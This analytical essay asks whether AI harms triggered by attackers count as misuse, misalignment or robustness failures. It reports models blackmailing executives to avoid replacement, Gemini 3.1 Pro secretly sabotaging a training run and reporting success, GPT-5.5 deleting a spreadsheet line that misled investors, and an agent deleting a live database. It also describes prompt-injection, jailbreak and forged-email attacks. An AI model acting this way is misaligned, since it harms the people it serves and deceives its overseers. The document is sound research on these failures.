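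Outsiders exploited a victim's own AI in the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. According to The News International's *How a fake job interview helped hackers execute a $6.3 billion binance*, the attackers used a compromised workstation and an internal AI tool to get into two developers' systems. In UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*, the security executive Ori Segal calls the use of the internal AI the new element, because specialists more often discuss hackers' own use of AI than the risks from companies' own AI tools.

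The Binance attackers were outsiders, but requests from an employee's workstation may have looked to the tool like an ordinary user's. "Misuse" fits either way, because neither account suggests that the tool itself chose a harmful act. In the planted-facts case, the model does choose a harmful act, and a definition based only on the attacker doesn't cover that choice.

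## The view that it is misalignment

In the forged-note story, the forger supplied only false news. The model thought of the threat, understood what it was and sent it for a goal of its own. On the misalignment view, that choice is enough to make the behavior misalignment. An employee who blackmailed a manager after reading a forged dismissal letter would still be a blackmailer, and the employer would have good reason to fire them even after the police had caught the forger.

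The main evidence is the blackmail study, in which models chose harm to protect themselves or an assigned goal, though no one had told them to. Anthropic's announcement of the study, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, attributes the behavior to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion. A model does not have to like doing harm to count as misaligned on this view. According to Anthropic, the models preferred ethical means when they had them but would use harmful ones if nothing else worked.

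### Reasons inside and outside the model

Shah and colleagues call an AI system's behavior misaligned if it causes harm for intrinsic reasons that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so the factor must be present in the model or its training.

The first step in applying the test is to find the factor that explains a harmful output. The second is to check whether that factor is inside the model. It counts as intrinsic if researchers could train a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) to predict it, even if the model can't put it into words. The last step is to ask whether the designers would accept the factor as a reason for acting that way.

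One example is a model whose comments on an argument agreed with the user's stated opinion 80% of the time. Two possible causes would both be intrinsic to the model. The training data might have rewarded agreement because human raters preferred answers that agreed with them, or some part of the model's processing might infer the user's feelings and adjust the verdict accordingly.

Shah and colleagues illustrate an extrinsic reason with an AI system that tells a joke about death to a user who is at a funeral. The joke would normally have been funny, and no one had told the system where the user was. They call this a mistake because the harm depended on a fact outside the model.

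In the planted-facts case, the forgery is also a fact outside the model, but a blackmail threat hurts the executive whether or not the replacement is real. The model's readiness to use an affair as leverage explains the threat. No developer would endorse that readiness, so by this test the event is misalignment.

Shah and colleagues also claim that examining the model is enough to judge whether it is misaligned on a specific input. They trace misalignment to two sources. In specification gaming, the training rewards something other than what the designers wanted. In goal misgeneralization, the model learns an unintended goal that fits the training data but leads to bad results in new situations. Both are properties of the AI system, whereas assessing misuse or mistakes requires looking at the wider setting in which people use it. So if a model responds to a note with blackmail, the verdict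 is the same whether the note is genuine or an identical forgery, whereas under Chen and colleagues' definitions the verdicts differ.

The claim has limits. An examiner still has to know what the developers would endorse, and the verdict covers only the input examined, so a model that passes on one note may fail on another.

By contrast, the test classifies the false-justification case as a mistake, because it is much closer to the funeral joke. The model sends a mock threat because a notice says that the executive has agreed to a drill, and developers could accept that reason. The email does harm only because the executive never agreed, and the model did not have that information. Examining the model would show that it was not misaligned, but would not show that the email had frightened anyone.

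That verdict assumes the model sincerely believed the notice was real. If a probe could detect that the model had registered the notice as probably fake, then the model knew this in Shah and colleagues' broad sense, and its reason for sending the threat would have to be reexamined. Training can also produce a convenient belief. In another of their examples, a share-trading model is rewarded for making money and penalized only when it is caught insider trading. It may come to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate, which Shah and colleagues count as misalignment because training produced the belief.

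Some planted instructions are obviously harmful, such as an order to threaten an executive. A model that carries out this order does so because it follows commands in other people's emails. That tendency is part of the model, and no developer would endorse it. Other planted instructions look routine, such as an order to change a vendor's payment details, which does harm because the new account belongs to a thief. The model doesn't have that information, so obeying looks more like a mistake than misalignment.

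Yet the same tendency to obey strangers was involved both times. One could also blame the failure in the drill email case on gullibility, which is a trait of the model too. Almost every failure has some cause in the model, so the classification depends on which cause one treats as the reason. The funeral example suggests asking whether the harm depended crucially on something the model was not in a position to know. This test helps, but people can still disagree about how much a model should have suspected.

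### What the model is trying to do

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses a simpler criterion. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He means this to describe A's motives, not its knowledge or ability. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called the property "intent alignment" and described a system as misaligned if it is not trying to do what people want.

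In his example, an assistant thinks H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it is trying to get H what H wants and is only wrong about what that is.

The false-justification case is a lot like buying the apples, because the model believes the company wants a mock threat and tries to provide one. Christiano would expect an aligned assistant to consider asking first, weighing how important the decision is against how annoying the question would be. But he allows that it may misjudge this too, so a model that should have checked with the executive could be careless and still aligned.

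The blackmailing model is much harder to describe as trying to do what the company wants. The company does not want anyone to blackmail its staff, and nothing in the forged note suggests otherwise. The assigned goal in Anthropic's study complicates this a little, because a model told to serve American interests might see itself as carrying out its operator's original wishes against the current managers. But that defense is weakened by the fact that Opus 4 usually blackmailed even without a goal conflict, and sometimes did so when explicitly told not to.

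Christiano's account and DeepMind's test classify obedience to planted instructions differently. A model that mistakes an outsider's order for its operator's is trying to do what it thinks the operator wants, so Christiano's definition makes it aligned but mistaken, even if the order is to threaten someone. The DeepMind test, from Shah and colleagues, measures behavior against the developer's intent, and it counts the threat as misaligned because no developer wants it sent. Some models may also act on any command in their input without representing anyone as wanting anything, and it is unclear whether they are "trying" in Christiano's sense.

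Christiano calls his definition "extremely imprecise." He does not think one can infer a system's motives from the objective it was trained on. He points out that evolution optimized humans for reproduction, but it would be wrong to conclude that people have an incentive to maximize it. He considers the phrase "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying".

This imprecision matters for the blackmail results because they have a rival explanation. In research published in May 2026, Anthropic suggests that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs behave. On a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A model that is continuing a story may not be trying to survive at all. DeepMind's test works better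 in this case, because expectations learned from science fiction are still part of the model, and Anthropic would not endorse the model acting on them with a company's email account.

### Conflicts between norms

Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms can conflict. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that the most effective and persistent attacks on language models exploit such conflicts. Most of his examples are requested cases, in which a user wants forbidden content, and he presents the problem as a failure to prevent misuse. But he blames the way developers align models, so his argument supports the misalignment view even when a malicious person provokes the misbehavior.

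In one of Millière's attack templates, a user who is sad that no one else will practice with them begs for help preparing for a school debate. The model must argue one side of a morally sensitive question without hedging, and an attacker can choose a question that calls for a hateful tirade. Millière denies that this works by fooling the model about the world. The story is plausible, and even if it were true, helping the student would conflict with refusing to write hate speech. The planted-facts case is similar, since the threat would be wrong even if the note were genuine.

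Millière's explanation is that current training produces shallow dispositions. In preference fine-tuning, human or machine raters compare a model's answers, and the training shifts the model toward the ones they prefer. The model learns to refuse requests that resemble those in its training data, but it keeps the underlying abilities. Millière cites evidence that one common form of this training mainly changes the first few words of a response to a sensitive prompt. An unfamiliar prompt may activate both the disposition to help and the disposition to avoid harm. On his account, an ordinary language model has no process for weighing the two, so the wording of the prompt, which the attacker chooses, determines which one the model acts on.

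People face such conflicts too. Millière borrows an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross, in which keeping a promise conflicts with preventing a serious accident. Both duties count, but a person can weigh them and conclude that preventing the accident matters more. Con artists try to prevent this weighing. A caller who claims to be a colleague locked out of critical files just before a deadline sets the duty to help against the duty to follow security rules. People give in more easily when stressed or overworked. With time to think, an employee can consider what would happen if she refused and whether there is a safer way to help.

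Millière thinks this capacity explains why people resist such tricks better than models do. That is plausible, but he draws on separate research about people and about models, not on an experiment that tested both with the same attack.

Millière's evidence suggests that reasoning at length before answering does not reliably supply the missing deliberation. His templates also worked on DeepSeek-R1, which displays its reasoning. That reasoning sometimes included a safety concern, but the model still produced the harmful content. In another test, it refused in its final answer but had already written out the dangerous information while reasoning. He also cites a benchmark on which OpenAI's o1 failed to resist 28% of attacks, although it did better than an earlier model without such reasoning. Both models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

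Anthropic's later work supports his diagnosis but gives more grounds for optimism. Anthropic concluded that the blackmail by Claude 4 models came largely from a gap in their safety training, which had consisted mostly of chats without tool use. It first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant declining very similar temptations, but this reduced the average rate of misbehavior on three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas, was at least as effective.

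Training the model to copy the right action generalized poorly, as Millière would expect. Training it on the reasons for the action worked much better, which fits his suggestion that developers should train models to reason about their rules. But the "reasoning" in these transcripts was the explanation the model gave the user, and Anthropic had turned off its extended thinking, so the results do not establish that the model now deliberates before it acts.

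Millière's account supports the misalignment view but complicates it in one respect. If the more strongly activated disposition determines what a model does, the model's written weighing of its options may have no effect on the decision. The blackmail would still have an intrinsic reason, but it would be misleading to say that the model thought it over and chose to do wrong.

### Failures of belief and failures of choice

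A critic might object that any system fails under enough pressure. People give up secrets under torture and fall for good forgeries, and no one concludes that they had bad values. If an attacker can keep trying until something works, success may reflect only the attacker's persistence.

This objection conflates two kinds of failure. In a failure of belief, such as sending the drill email, the act would be acceptable if the agent's beliefs were true. In a failure of choice, such as sending the blackmail email, the act would be wrong even then.

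The objection is right about failures of belief. No one can check everything, so a good enough forgery can deceive anyone, however good their values. Failures of choice are not inevitable in the same way, because a model that believes it will be replaced at five o'clock can still keep answering mail until then.

The pressure in Anthropic's study was also fairly mild compared with torture. Several 2026 models almost never gave in to it, so the emails did not make blackmail inevitable, even if those models did better partly because they recognized the test. If someone does find a provocation that works on them, the charge of misalignment would be a matter of degree. It would be more serious for a model that blackmails over a routine upgrade than for one that does so only to prevent a massacre. Millière adds that haste and mental overload, which explain many human failures, do not constrain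 AI systems in the same way. He thinks developers should aim to make these systems more resistant to pressure than humans are.

When reviewing transcripts, Lynch and colleagues similarly distinguish a model that missed the problem from one that understood it and went ahead, because the two cases call for different safeguards. They consider what the model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had, what it wrote while reasoning and how it behaved in similar runs.

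Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly chose to sabotage a training run. In one transcript, the model reasoned that cancelling the run would alert the team. It planted a file of zeros so that the run would have no real effect, then reported that everything had gone well. It admitted the change only after the project lead asked direct questions.

A fraud scenario from the same research is harder to classify. A startup founder asked GPT-5.5 to delete a line from a company spreadsheet that recorded a $35,000 transfer to himself. He said the line was out of date and came from a scenario-planning exercise. If that had been true, deleting it would have been harmless, so his request worked like a false justification, although it came from a user and not an outsider. But the model deleted the line even though it had read a lawyer's instruction not to send investors a figure without her approval, and an investor's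 complaint that the figure looked low. In a similar run, GPT-5.5 recognized that the figure would mislead investors and refused to send it. The model could evidently spot the problem, but that does not prove it had done so when it deleted the line.

### Reasons a model does not write down

Distinguishing a failure of belief from a failure of choice requires knowing what the model believed, and its written reasoning is an unreliable guide. *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives* explains that the researchers prompted every model outside the Claude family to write out its reasoning. A model that calls blackmail unethical there may be writing what such deliberations usually contain. In Millière's tests of DeepSeek-R1, the safety concerns the model wrote down seemed to have little effect on its answers. A model may also have recognized a harm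 that it never mentions.

Shah and colleagues propose a standard called informed oversight. Overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything that a model "knew" when it produced an output and always judged correctly whether to endorse it. This knowledge would include things the model cannot express, much like a person's unconscious biases. The standard does not rely on written reasoning, because a probe could find a reason that the model never states. Shah and colleagues do not know whether the approach will work in practice.

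The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic has used its natural language autoencoders to assess Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. These tools produce text that can reveal some of a model's reasoning, but far from everything it knew.

Controlled comparisons are stronger evidence because they don't rely on the model's account of itself. Researchers can change one fact at a time, as Anthropic did with the replacement threat and the goal conflict, to see which facts the blackmail depends on. But they cannot easily tell from such comparisons whether the model wants to stay in service or is playing an AI character who does. The case for calling the blackmail misalignment is therefore stronger than the case that the model wanted to survive.

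## The view that it is a robustness failure

A security specialist might reply to the misalignment view that the blackmail shows more about the attacker's persistence than about the model. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that it is almost always possible to construct an input that makes a trained neural network behave in a chosen way. If nearly every network has such inputs, finding one does little to distinguish models with bad values from models with good ones.

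A model that misbehaves on one input in a million may be a minor problem in ordinary use, but an attacker needs to find only one such input. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe many safety problems as problems of reducing risk over a fairly stable range of natural inputs, and security problems as a game against an opponent who adapts. Roughly, if L(f, x) is the harm that model f does on input x, safety work tries to reduce the average of L(f, x) over ordinary inputs. Security work tries to reduce its maximum over every input an attacker could supply, which can be very high even when the average is tiny.

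*AI Safety vs. AI Security* illustrates the difference with messages sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the recipient detect accidental garbling. But an attacker can alter the message and compute a new checksum, so detecting deliberate changes requires a code computed with a secret key. Engineers choose between these tools based on what an attacker can do.

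Qi and colleagues apply similar reasoning to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. They argue that, from a security perspective, the guardrail is a critical property of the system, so breaking it is a failure even if little harm follows. This is their reply to critics who object that a jailbroken model's bomb-making advice is too naive to be dangerous. An engineer could treat the forged note in the same way, by working out which messages reach the agent, which ones change its behavior and how to prevent that. On this view, asking whether the agent wanted to survive doesn't help the engineer fix the problem.

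### From altered images to aligned models

Much of the early research on adversarial attacks concerned image classifiers. Researchers found that they could alter a picture slightly and make a classifier give it almost any label they chose. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), mentions altered images that made systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Explaining these errors didn't require a theory of the classifier's values.

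*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists robustness and alignment as separate problems. It describes robustness as making models resilient to adversaries, unusual situations and rare extreme events, and alignment as building models that represent and safely pursue hard-to-specify human values. It puts detecting malicious use under a third heading, monitoring. The paper also urges researchers to look beyond tiny changes to images, since someone trying to get malware past a detector does not care whether the file resembles a harmless one. A forged email that anyone can read is an adversarial input in this broader sense.

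Two years later, Carlini and colleagues combined the two problems by asking whether models trained to be helpful and harmless stay that way on the worst input an attacker can find. They ran automated searches for short pieces of text that would make a model produce toxic words. With the text placed after the user's question, the better search succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-2, which had no safety training, but only 8% against Vicuna, which had some. The low rate was weak evidence that Vicuna was safe, because the searches also often failed in test cases where the researchers knew that a successful input existed. The researchers had much more success with images, which they could alter to make models that accept both images and text produce arbitrary harmful output. They conjectured that better text attacks would achieve the same control.

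Text attacks did improve, and in 2024 Qi and colleagues wrote that jailbreaks easily circumvented existing alignment training, although they stressed that the training still reduced accidental harm. *LocalAlign* (Gong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes an attack called GCG, which uses access to a model's internals to search for text that produces a chosen response. GCG worked even on models trained to ignore planted commands, though a newer training method brought its success rate below 10% in most tests.

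### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer a theoretical reason to expect such attacks. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can draw out any behavior to which a model gives a nonzero probability. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

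P is the probability the unprompted model assigns to text, P₋ and P₊ are its ill-behaved and well-behaved components, and α is the weight of P₋. A function B scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and B_P(s) is the expected score of the model's next sentence after prompt s.

The theorem also requires that the expected score of P₋ be at most γ, a negative number, after every prompt. A positive number β measures how easy the components are to tell apart. In text that P₋ generates, the logarithm of the ratio of each new sentence's probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ must be more than β on average.

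If α is greater than zero and these conditions hold, then for every ε > 0 there is a prompt s* such that B_P(s*) < γ + ε. Its length in sentences is:

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

However small the weight of the ill-behaved component, P₋, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as the theorem's ceiling for that component. This is because a language model continues a text in the manner of whichever source probably produced it. Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the odds that P₋ produced the text by roughly e^β, so the odds grow exponentially with the number of such sentences in the prompt.

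Suppose β is 5, the low end of the range that Wolf and colleagues estimated for LLaMA models, and ε is 0.1. If α is one in a million, the formula gives 3.5, so four sentences are enough. If α is one in a billion, five are enough. So if training made the ill-behaved component a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need about one more sentence.

Wolf and colleagues also tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat. They could not extract the model's real components, so they trained a copy to behave badly and fed the copy's sentences to the original. The original began to behave badly too after roughly three sentences, about as many as their estimates predicted.

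The theorem's assumptions exclude many cases. It guarantees nothing if α is exactly zero, though that seems hard to verify for a real model. It also requires an ill-behaved component that is bad after every prompt. A model that behaves well almost everywhere and blackmails only in one kind of crisis may not contain such a component. The two components must also remain distinguishable as the text gets longer, and no one can be steering the model's internal activity while it runs. Finally, the theorem measures behavior only in the next sentence, whereas an agent may carry out a plan over many steps.

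The prompts in the proof are also samples of bad behavior, unlike a routine-looking message from the IT department. The theorem gives a reason to expect determined attackers to succeed at something, but does not predict that false news of a replacement will lead to blackmail.

### Current resistance to planted instructions

Recent measurements depend heavily on what the attacker asks for. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark of attacks that stay close to the user's task. In its example, a user asks for a workshop announcement based on planning notes. An attacker who can add text to the notes might order the assistant to print "HACKED" instead. A subtler attacker might order it to change the starting time from 10 to 11 a.m., which would leave a normal-looking announcement with one false detail.

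The researchers tried three planted instructions of each kind on every task. The table gives the share of language tasks, such as answering questions about a document, in which at least one of the three worked. The fixed targets were goals chosen without regard to the task, such as advertising a product.

| Model | Fixed target | Task-related error | Task-related harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
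| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

The other columns show that most of these models are vulnerable, although they seem close to immune in the first column. They include Meta-SecAlign-70B, whose developers trained it specifically to resist prompt injection. Agents showed a similar pattern on two sets of tasks. Fixed-target attacks succeeded at most 6.3% of the time, while attacks aimed at task-related errors succeeded between 7.5% and 43.4% of the time. These rates are not strictly comparable, because the researchers usually counted a task-related attack as successful once the agent made the specified tool call, but judged fixed-target attacks by their effects.

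A determined attacker would probably succeed more often than these rates suggest, because the researchers wrote the instructions in advance, did not adapt them to any model and did not disguise them. However, they ran the six commercial models with reasoning turned off or set low, and those models might resist more attacks at higher reasoning settings.

These results are good evidence that following planted instructions is a robustness failure. It is hard to imagine what values would lead a model to misstate a workshop's starting time. A simpler explanation is that the model follows instructions from unauthorized sources. Values may still play some part, because every model followed the harmful instructions less often than the merely incorrect ones. The models may sometimes have refused because of the harm, although the two sets of instructions also differed in other ways.

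### Injected commands and false facts

All of these attacks relied on commands. Gong and colleagues' simulated attacker could add instructions to a document but not change its existing text. A low score on their benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will respond well to planted facts.

An email assistant can ignore every command from a stranger and still do its job, but it needs the facts in the emails. The *LocalAlign* training method relies on this distinction between commands and facts. If the task is to say whether a forecast indicates a sunny or cloudy day, the method penalizes the model for changing its answer because of a planted command, but deliberately leaves it free to change its answer when the forecast itself changes. Even if this training worked perfectly, the model could still believe the forged note about its replacement.

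Gong and colleagues cite PIArena, a platform that tests models on disinformation with no explicit command. But a model that repeats a planted falsehood has failed only by believing it, whereas in the planted-facts case the model also chooses badly.

### Where security taxonomies put the five cases

The distinction between commands and facts also complicates the taxonomies that security teams use to classify attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe robustness as a system's ability to withstand attacks and leave out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, so their scheme does not cover the natural case. Their index lists "Misaligned Outputs" under integrity violations. An attacker can therefore cause misaligned outputs in NIST's terminology, whereas under Chen and colleagues' definitions the attacker's malice rules out misalignment.

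OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, released a top ten for AI agents in December 2025. The first entry is Agent Goal Hijack, and one example is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data (OWASP, 2025). The security company Aikido summarizes the entry as an attacker altering an agent's objectives or decision path. That wording could cover planted facts, since it does not require a command. The same event could also fit the tenth entry, Rogue Agents, which Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes as compromised or malicious agents that deviate from their intended goals and act as insider threats.

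MITRE ATLAS is another catalog of threats to AI systems. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) judged in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that it covered AI security but not harmful content or the risks of agents using tools and working together. They were comparing it with their own framework, and ATLAS may have changed since. The forger's methods clearly belong in a catalog of attacks, but an agent that blackmails someone without an attacker's involvement has no obvious place there.

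Cisco has since tried to cover both. Its *Evolving With Agentic Risk* describes a 2026 revision that merges prompt injection and jailbreaking into one category, Goal Hijacking, because they share many techniques and even researchers disagree about the hardest cases. A new category, Agentic Autonomy Failures, covers agents that exceed their authority, drift toward a different goal or game a measure of success. Cisco's examples include a coding agent that deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions not to make changes.

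If a user, attacker, tool response or poisoned document introduces the new direction, Cisco counts the event as Goal Hijacking. Applied to the five cases, the rule gives roughly these results:

| Case | Cisco category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Requested case | Goal Hijacking | The user asks for the threat |
| Planted-instruction case | Goal Hijacking | The outsider's email orders the threat |
| Planted-facts case | Unclear | The email provokes the threat but does not ask for it |
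| False-justification case | Probably Goal Hijacking | The forged notice suggests sending mock threats, though it may not order them |
| Natural case | Agentic Autonomy Failures | The agent thinks of the threat with no outside direction |

The planted-facts case is unclear because Cisco describes the boundary in two ways. Goal drift requires no identifiable external instruction, and the forged note contains no instruction. But Cisco also contrasts an agent that drifted on its own with one that was pushed, and the note certainly pushed this one. Cisco separates the two kinds of failure because it thinks they need different controls. Here a company might need both, since it has to keep out the forger and also deal with an agent that responded to bad news with blackmail.

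### What is supposed to be robust

Calling something a robustness failure requires saying what was supposed to be robust. With the altered stop sign, it was the classifier's ability to recognize signs. With the workshop announcement, it was the assistant's tendency to take orders only from people with authority over it. With the fake security drill, it was the agent's ability to spot a forgery. Describing the model's values would add little in these cases.

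When the facts were planted, the model also missed a forgery, but the thing that failed was its unwillingness to blackmail people. If that unwillingness should have been robust, then the complaint is that the model's good values did not hold up under pressure, which is close to what the misalignment view claims.

Researchers who study robustness have also found robustness and alignment hard to separate. Hendrycks and colleagues class unintended goals, such as self-preservation, as an alignment problem. They also argue that a learned measure of human values must be adversarially robust, because a system trained to score well on it would have an incentive to exploit its errors. Carlini and colleagues write of an attack causing a model to "become misaligned", and they use attacks mainly to measure a model's worst-case behavior, whether or not a real attacker exists. Even Wolf and colleagues'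 theorem gives the misalignment view some support, since the prompt in their proof only brings out an ill-behaved component already in the model.

The robustness label has an advantage over the misuse label. Hendrycks and colleagues include unusual situations as well as adversaries under robustness, so misbehavior provoked by a genuine replacement notice and by an identical forgery can count as the same kind of failure. The drawback is that almost any misbehavior in rare circumstances then counts as a robustness failure, including behavior that everyone would also call misaligned.

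A defender of the robustness view can accept this overlap and still argue that the mechanisms differ. Carlini and colleagues did not try to keep their adversarial inputs meaningful. A model that produces abuse after reading gibberish has probably not weighed any options, and changing a few characters might make the failure disappear. If a model blackmails because of what a replacement notice means, rewording the notice should not stop it. Testing reworded notices would therefore help show which explanation fits.

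Anthropic's experiments give some support to both explanations. The blackmail disappeared without the two triggers, so the models were responding to what the emails meant. But Llama 4 Maverick blackmailed only after a small addition to its prompt, which suggests that the details of the prompt mattered too.

The fixes may also differ. Training a model to ignore commands in incoming email would not protect against a forged note that contains no command. Training that improved the model's ethical reasoning might stop the blackmail but leave the model willing to put the wrong time in a workshop announcement.

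## The view that one label is not enough

The misuse, misalignment and robustness views are each partly right about the forged-note story, so it may be a mistake to choose between them. Some critics of the usual labels have suggested merging misuse and misalignment into one category. Others have suggested nearly the opposite, which is to record more about each event than any single category can hold.

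### Ngo's case for merging them

Richard Ngo (2024) argued for merging misuse and misalignment in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on research at OpenAI. The event's speakers disagreed about how many types of AI risk there are, but by Ngo's account they all recognized at least these two. He asked, as a provocation, whether people should stop distinguishing them.

The argument starts from the shift from tools to agents. A person misusing an agent will basically tell it to do something by itself. The agent may then act much like one that came up with the same plan unprompted. The two cases differ only in "the very first bit", where the plan came from, and Ngo doubts that threats should be classified by that difference.

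Ngo first argues that the distinction between misuse and misalignment is not useful for technical work, because people trying hard to prevent misuse do much of what they would do to prevent misalignment. Monitoring users and monitoring models require much of the same infrastructure. Looking for a model that will abruptly switch to a hidden goal is like looking for a backdoor, a behavior that someone has trained into a model to appear on a certain cue. Some researchers worry that AIs will pass each other hidden messages. Ngo sees this as the jailbreaking problem with an AI in place of the human, since in both cases a model receives an input that makes it do something bad.

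The forged note supports this step, because finding out which emails would lead an agent to blackmail someone is the same research problem whether a forger or the real IT department writes them.

Ngo's second step is about governance, where the labels group together threats that need different policies. People usually discuss bioweapons as a misuse problem in which terrorists get help from freely available models, which is a reason not to release such models. But Ngo thinks military programs probably build most of the worst bioweapons. States will have capable AI whatever anyone releases, so someone worried about state programs might want more open models to help defenders. Misalignment covers threats that are just as different, such as a misaligned AI on a lone server in the Bahamas and one deployed throughout a major military.

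Ngo proposes replacing the two labels with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs, such as a terrorist group or a lawbreaking corporation, that tries to grab power in illegitimate ways. Ngo says it is usually unnecessary to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge. The coalition's size matters more, because small coalitions are a danger of decentralized AI and large ones are a danger of centralized AI.

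This replacement fits the forged note badly. The forger and the agent share no goal, the agent does not know the forger exists, and neither is obviously grabbing power. Ngo had much larger threats in mind, and it may well be possible to plan against a hostile group without knowing who leads it. But a company investigating one threatening email needs to know what its agent would do without the forger, which is harder to see if the two are described as a "coalition".

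The forum post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* makes a related complaint about the labels for catastrophic risks. "Accident" suggests something unpredictable and "misuse" suggests a supervillain, while its author worries more about somewhat selfish people who accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit. The older vocabulary is still in use despite such objections. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists catastrophic misuse and catastrophic misalignment as separate families of scenarios, although it says they are not mutually exclusive.

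### Keeping the categories but letting them overlap

Shah and colleagues take a milder position. They separate misuse from misalignment because the two need different defenses, but when an event involves both, they would mainly combine the defenses for each. They leave defenses specific to such mixed events to future work.

In Daniel Filan's interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Albanie, who co-wrote the paper, illustrates the difference with "know your customer" checks. These use a person's history in the outside world as evidence of their intentions, and a misaligned model has no such history to check. When Filan suggested that access controls for AI are somewhat similar, Albanie agreed about access control but saw the evidence for trusting someone as a separate matter. This partly answers Ngo's technical argument, since monitoring may serve both purposes but some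 tools work only on people.

Combining the two sets of defenses would only partly protect a company from the forged note. The forger is not a customer, so customer checks would miss them. Much of DeepMind's misuse plan aims to keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors, but writing a threatening email takes no special capability. The misalignment defenses are more useful because they include treating the model as an untrusted insider, so a monitor could check its outgoing mail regardless of what provoked it. Verifying news about the agent's own future might be one of the extra defenses needed in a mixed case.

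### Why the blame has no percentages

After an incident, managers may want to know how much of it was due to the attacker and how much to the model. Suppose one agent blackmails in 96% of cases when it receives the forged note (the rate Claude Opus 4 reached with both triggers) and never otherwise. A second agent never blackmails. The table gives the number of threats per 100 companies.

| | Forger sends the note | No one sends a note |
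|---|---|---|
| Agent that blackmails when provoked | 96 | 0 |
| Agent that never blackmails | 0 | 0 |

Each of the 96 threats needed both the forger and the agent, so either stopping the forger or replacing the agent would prevent them all. If a cause's share is the percentage of threats that removing it would prevent, the attacker and the model each have a share of 100%. Together the shares come to 192 threats, twice the number that occurred, because this method counts each threat once for each cause.

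Adding the causes one at a time does not show how much each contributed, because the result depends on the order. If we start with the safe agent and add the forger, nothing changes. Switching to the other agent then produces 96 threats, so the agent appears to account for all of them. If we switch agents before adding the forger, the forger appears to account for all of them instead. Nothing in the table favors either order.

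Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) imagine a group of people who smoke and drink and have 12 cases of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years. They would have 3 without smoking and 4 without alcohol, so smoking accounts for 75% of the cases and alcohol for 67%. In *The causal pie model*, Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch (2014) paraphrase Rothman's example of a light that needs a bulb, wiring, a switch, a grid and a power source. Each of the five is fully a cause of the light, which adds up to "500% causality".

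Percentages make sense when causes work separately. The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks fairly measures his work. If one prepares the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin thought it absurd to compare their work by the volume of mortar and brick. The forger and the model are like the second pair.

The apparent main cause can also depend on which factor varies. Rothman and Greenland describe fowl that develop yellow shanks only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the condition in only one and calls it genetic. A farmer who has only that strain, and feeds some birds white corn, attributes the condition to diet. Similarly, a laboratory that sends the same emails to 16 models will notice differences between models, while a security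 team that runs one model will notice which emails trigger misbehavior. Both have found a real cause without measuring how much it contributes.

It is possible to produce a split by adopting a rule. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, assign half the responsibility to each of two causes when both were needed. For a worker with lung cancer who had smoked and been around asbestos, their method gives 51.8% to smoking, 45.6% to asbestos and the rest to other factors. In the blackmail example it gives 0.96 / (2 × 0.96), or 50% each. But an agent that blackmailed in only 1% of attacks would also get 50%, because 0.01 / (2 × 0.01) is the same. The figure comes from the rule and reveals nothing about how dangerous the agent is. (Courts also divide liability, using legal rules.)

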